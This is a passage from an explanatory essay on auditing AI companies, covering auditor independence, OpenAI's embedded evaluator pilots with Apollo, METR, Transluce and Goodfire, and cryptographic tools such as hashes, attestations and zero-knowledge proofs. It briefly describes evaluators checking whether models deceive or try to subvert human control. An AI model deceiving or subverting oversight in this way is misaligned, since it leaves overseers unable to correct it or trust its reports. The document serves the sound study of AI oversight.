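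Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the audits, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls and give it a narrow task, while another could allow a thorough investigation, and both would have kept the same promise. The accord does leave this gap, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications.

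AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Listed companies also pay for their financial audits, but as Casper and colleagues explain, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules on auditor independence, and US regulators enforce them. AI auditors have no equivalent. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, proposes that evaluators shouldn't belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings.

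An auditor's affiliations can raise doubts about it, just as money can. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Hiring several auditors with different backgrounds, as the open letter recommends, would make it easier to see whether a conclusion depends on who reached it.

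### What OpenAI's assessors may see

The best evidence of what these auditors will see comes from OpenAI, which signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented this as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The assessors work inside the company and get access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models.

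Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice. The table compares their terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with the conditions in the open letter:

| | Open letter | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, data and records |
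| Publication | Findings and evidence, after limited redactions | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential evidence |
| Unfavourable findings | Protection from retaliation | Not in themselves a reason for redaction |
| What staff say | Candid one-to-one conversations | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The last rule could matter a lot if, for example, an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can't find the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. But it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work essential. Readers should look for passages about these limits first, since a clean report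 with large redactions is much weaker evidence than one with none.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce, a research organisation, will have staff on site for six weeks. They will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Of the four projects, Transluce's probably comes closest to auditing a disclosure, because system cards rely heavily on internal tests.

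Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent audit.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The pilot still gives outsiders far more than the black-box access that was normal when Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024.

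According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It makes less sense for an error in a system card, where it only lets more people rely on the wrong number.

Audit reports will need structured records too if anyone is to compare six companies. At a minimum, each report should have fields for the model version, the dates, the level of access, who paid, what the auditor asked for and didn't get, and how many passages the company redacted. The dates matter because a new model can quickly make an audit obsolete. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter, but OpenAI updated its Astra model twice between September and November.

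### Hashes that commit a company to a record

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that audits require. The simplest tool is the hash, the short code that C2PA manifests also use. If Pinterest published a hash of its moderation logs every month, nobody could read the logs from it, but a regulator who later demanded the logs for March could recompute the hash and see whether Pinterest had changed anything since publishing it.

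A company can also commit to many records and later reveal only a few. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which it publishes. Each round of pairing roughly halves the number of hashes, so 10,000 records take 14 rounds. To prove that one record was in the set, the company shows the auditor that record and about 14 other hashes. The other 9,999 records stay private. The auditor should choose the records at random after the company has published the hash, so that the company can't tidy up only the ones it expects to show.

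Hashing 10,000 records takes an ordinary computer less than a second. The company first has to add a random value to each record, because otherwise anyone could hash "AI used: yes" and "AI used: no" and see which one matches.

A hash can't show that a record was true when the company made it, or that the company included every record. It is most useful when the company has to commit to its records before it knows which entries will become embarrassing.

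### Proof that a model produced a result

An auditor may also want proof that a particular model got a particular test score, without receiving the model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs the test in a protected area of a processor, which even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. The hardware then signs a statement, called an attestation, that links the score to the exact model and test. The developer and the auditor keep the model's weights and the test questions secret from each other. The paper tests the prototype on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

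A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, while revealing nothing else about it. Producing the proof requires a great deal of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a test with 1,000 questions, one run each, would take up to 250 hours, or about ten days, and larger models would take longer.

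Both methods let the company choose which results to prove. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model that would each score 81% on average, and it tests each one on a fresh set of 1,000 questions. The best result will typically be about 83% through luck alone, and the company could publish a valid attestation for it. To prevent this, the company would have to name the version before the test and record every run.

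An attestation can't show that the test was good, that the model hadn't seen the questions in training, or that customers get the model that was tested. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals depended on its safeguards, so an attestation would have to cover those safeguards as well as the model.

### Privacy, trade secrets and tiered access

Companies have good reasons to limit who can query what, and the strongest is protecting personal data. Publishing only totals helps, but it can still expose individuals. Suppose a platform lets people count removed posts by town and age, and hides any total below ten. Somebody asks for the number of removals in a small town and gets 40, then asks for the number from users under 80 and gets 39. If the town has only one user aged 80 or older, the answers reveal that the platform removed one of that person's posts. Platforms can limit combinations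 of queries or add small random errors to the totals, but both make the data less useful to auditors.

Totals are also hard to check on their own. The six-monthly figures in platforms' transparency reports looked plausible until researchers could compare them with individual records. Auditors therefore need some way to access individual records, even if the public doesn't.

One workable solution is to give different groups different levels of access:

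| Who | What they can query | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | AI declarations, identifiers, dates, payers of ads, base models, totals | None |
| Vetted researchers | Individual records, including removed content | An approved project and a secure system |
| Regulators and contracted auditors | Logs, training data, model weights | Confidentiality rules, usually on site |

Trade secrets and security justify keeping weights and detailed training methods in the most restricted tier. They are much weaker arguments for hiding whether an advertiser ticked a box about AI, because the notice on the ad already reveals it. The main danger of tiers is that companies will move ordinary facts into the restricted ones, where journalists can't see them. A company that wants to restrict a field should have to explain what harm publishing it would cause.

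Delay can replace secrecy when information loses its sensitivity over time. A developer might reasonably wait until it has fixed a security flaw before describing it. But a three-month delay would make an ad library useless during a campaign, so each field needs its own time limit.

Small companies can reasonably object to the cost of audits. If an audit cost $200,000, it would take 10% of revenue at a company with $2 million in revenue, but only 0.002% at one with $10 billion. Desai warns that audits could become too expensive for smaller developers. Lawmakers can exempt small companies or ask less of them, as the EU's code does for some detectors. The cost objection is weak for Meta's AI declarations, since Meta already collects them in a named field.

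Companies may also use whatever auditors publish to prepare for the next audit. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then nobody else can judge whether the test was fair. An auditor can avoid this trade-off by publishing a hash of the questions before the test and the questions themselves afterwards. The developer can't prepare, and everyone can later check that the auditor didn't change the questions after seeing the answers. The auditor then has to write new questions for the next model.
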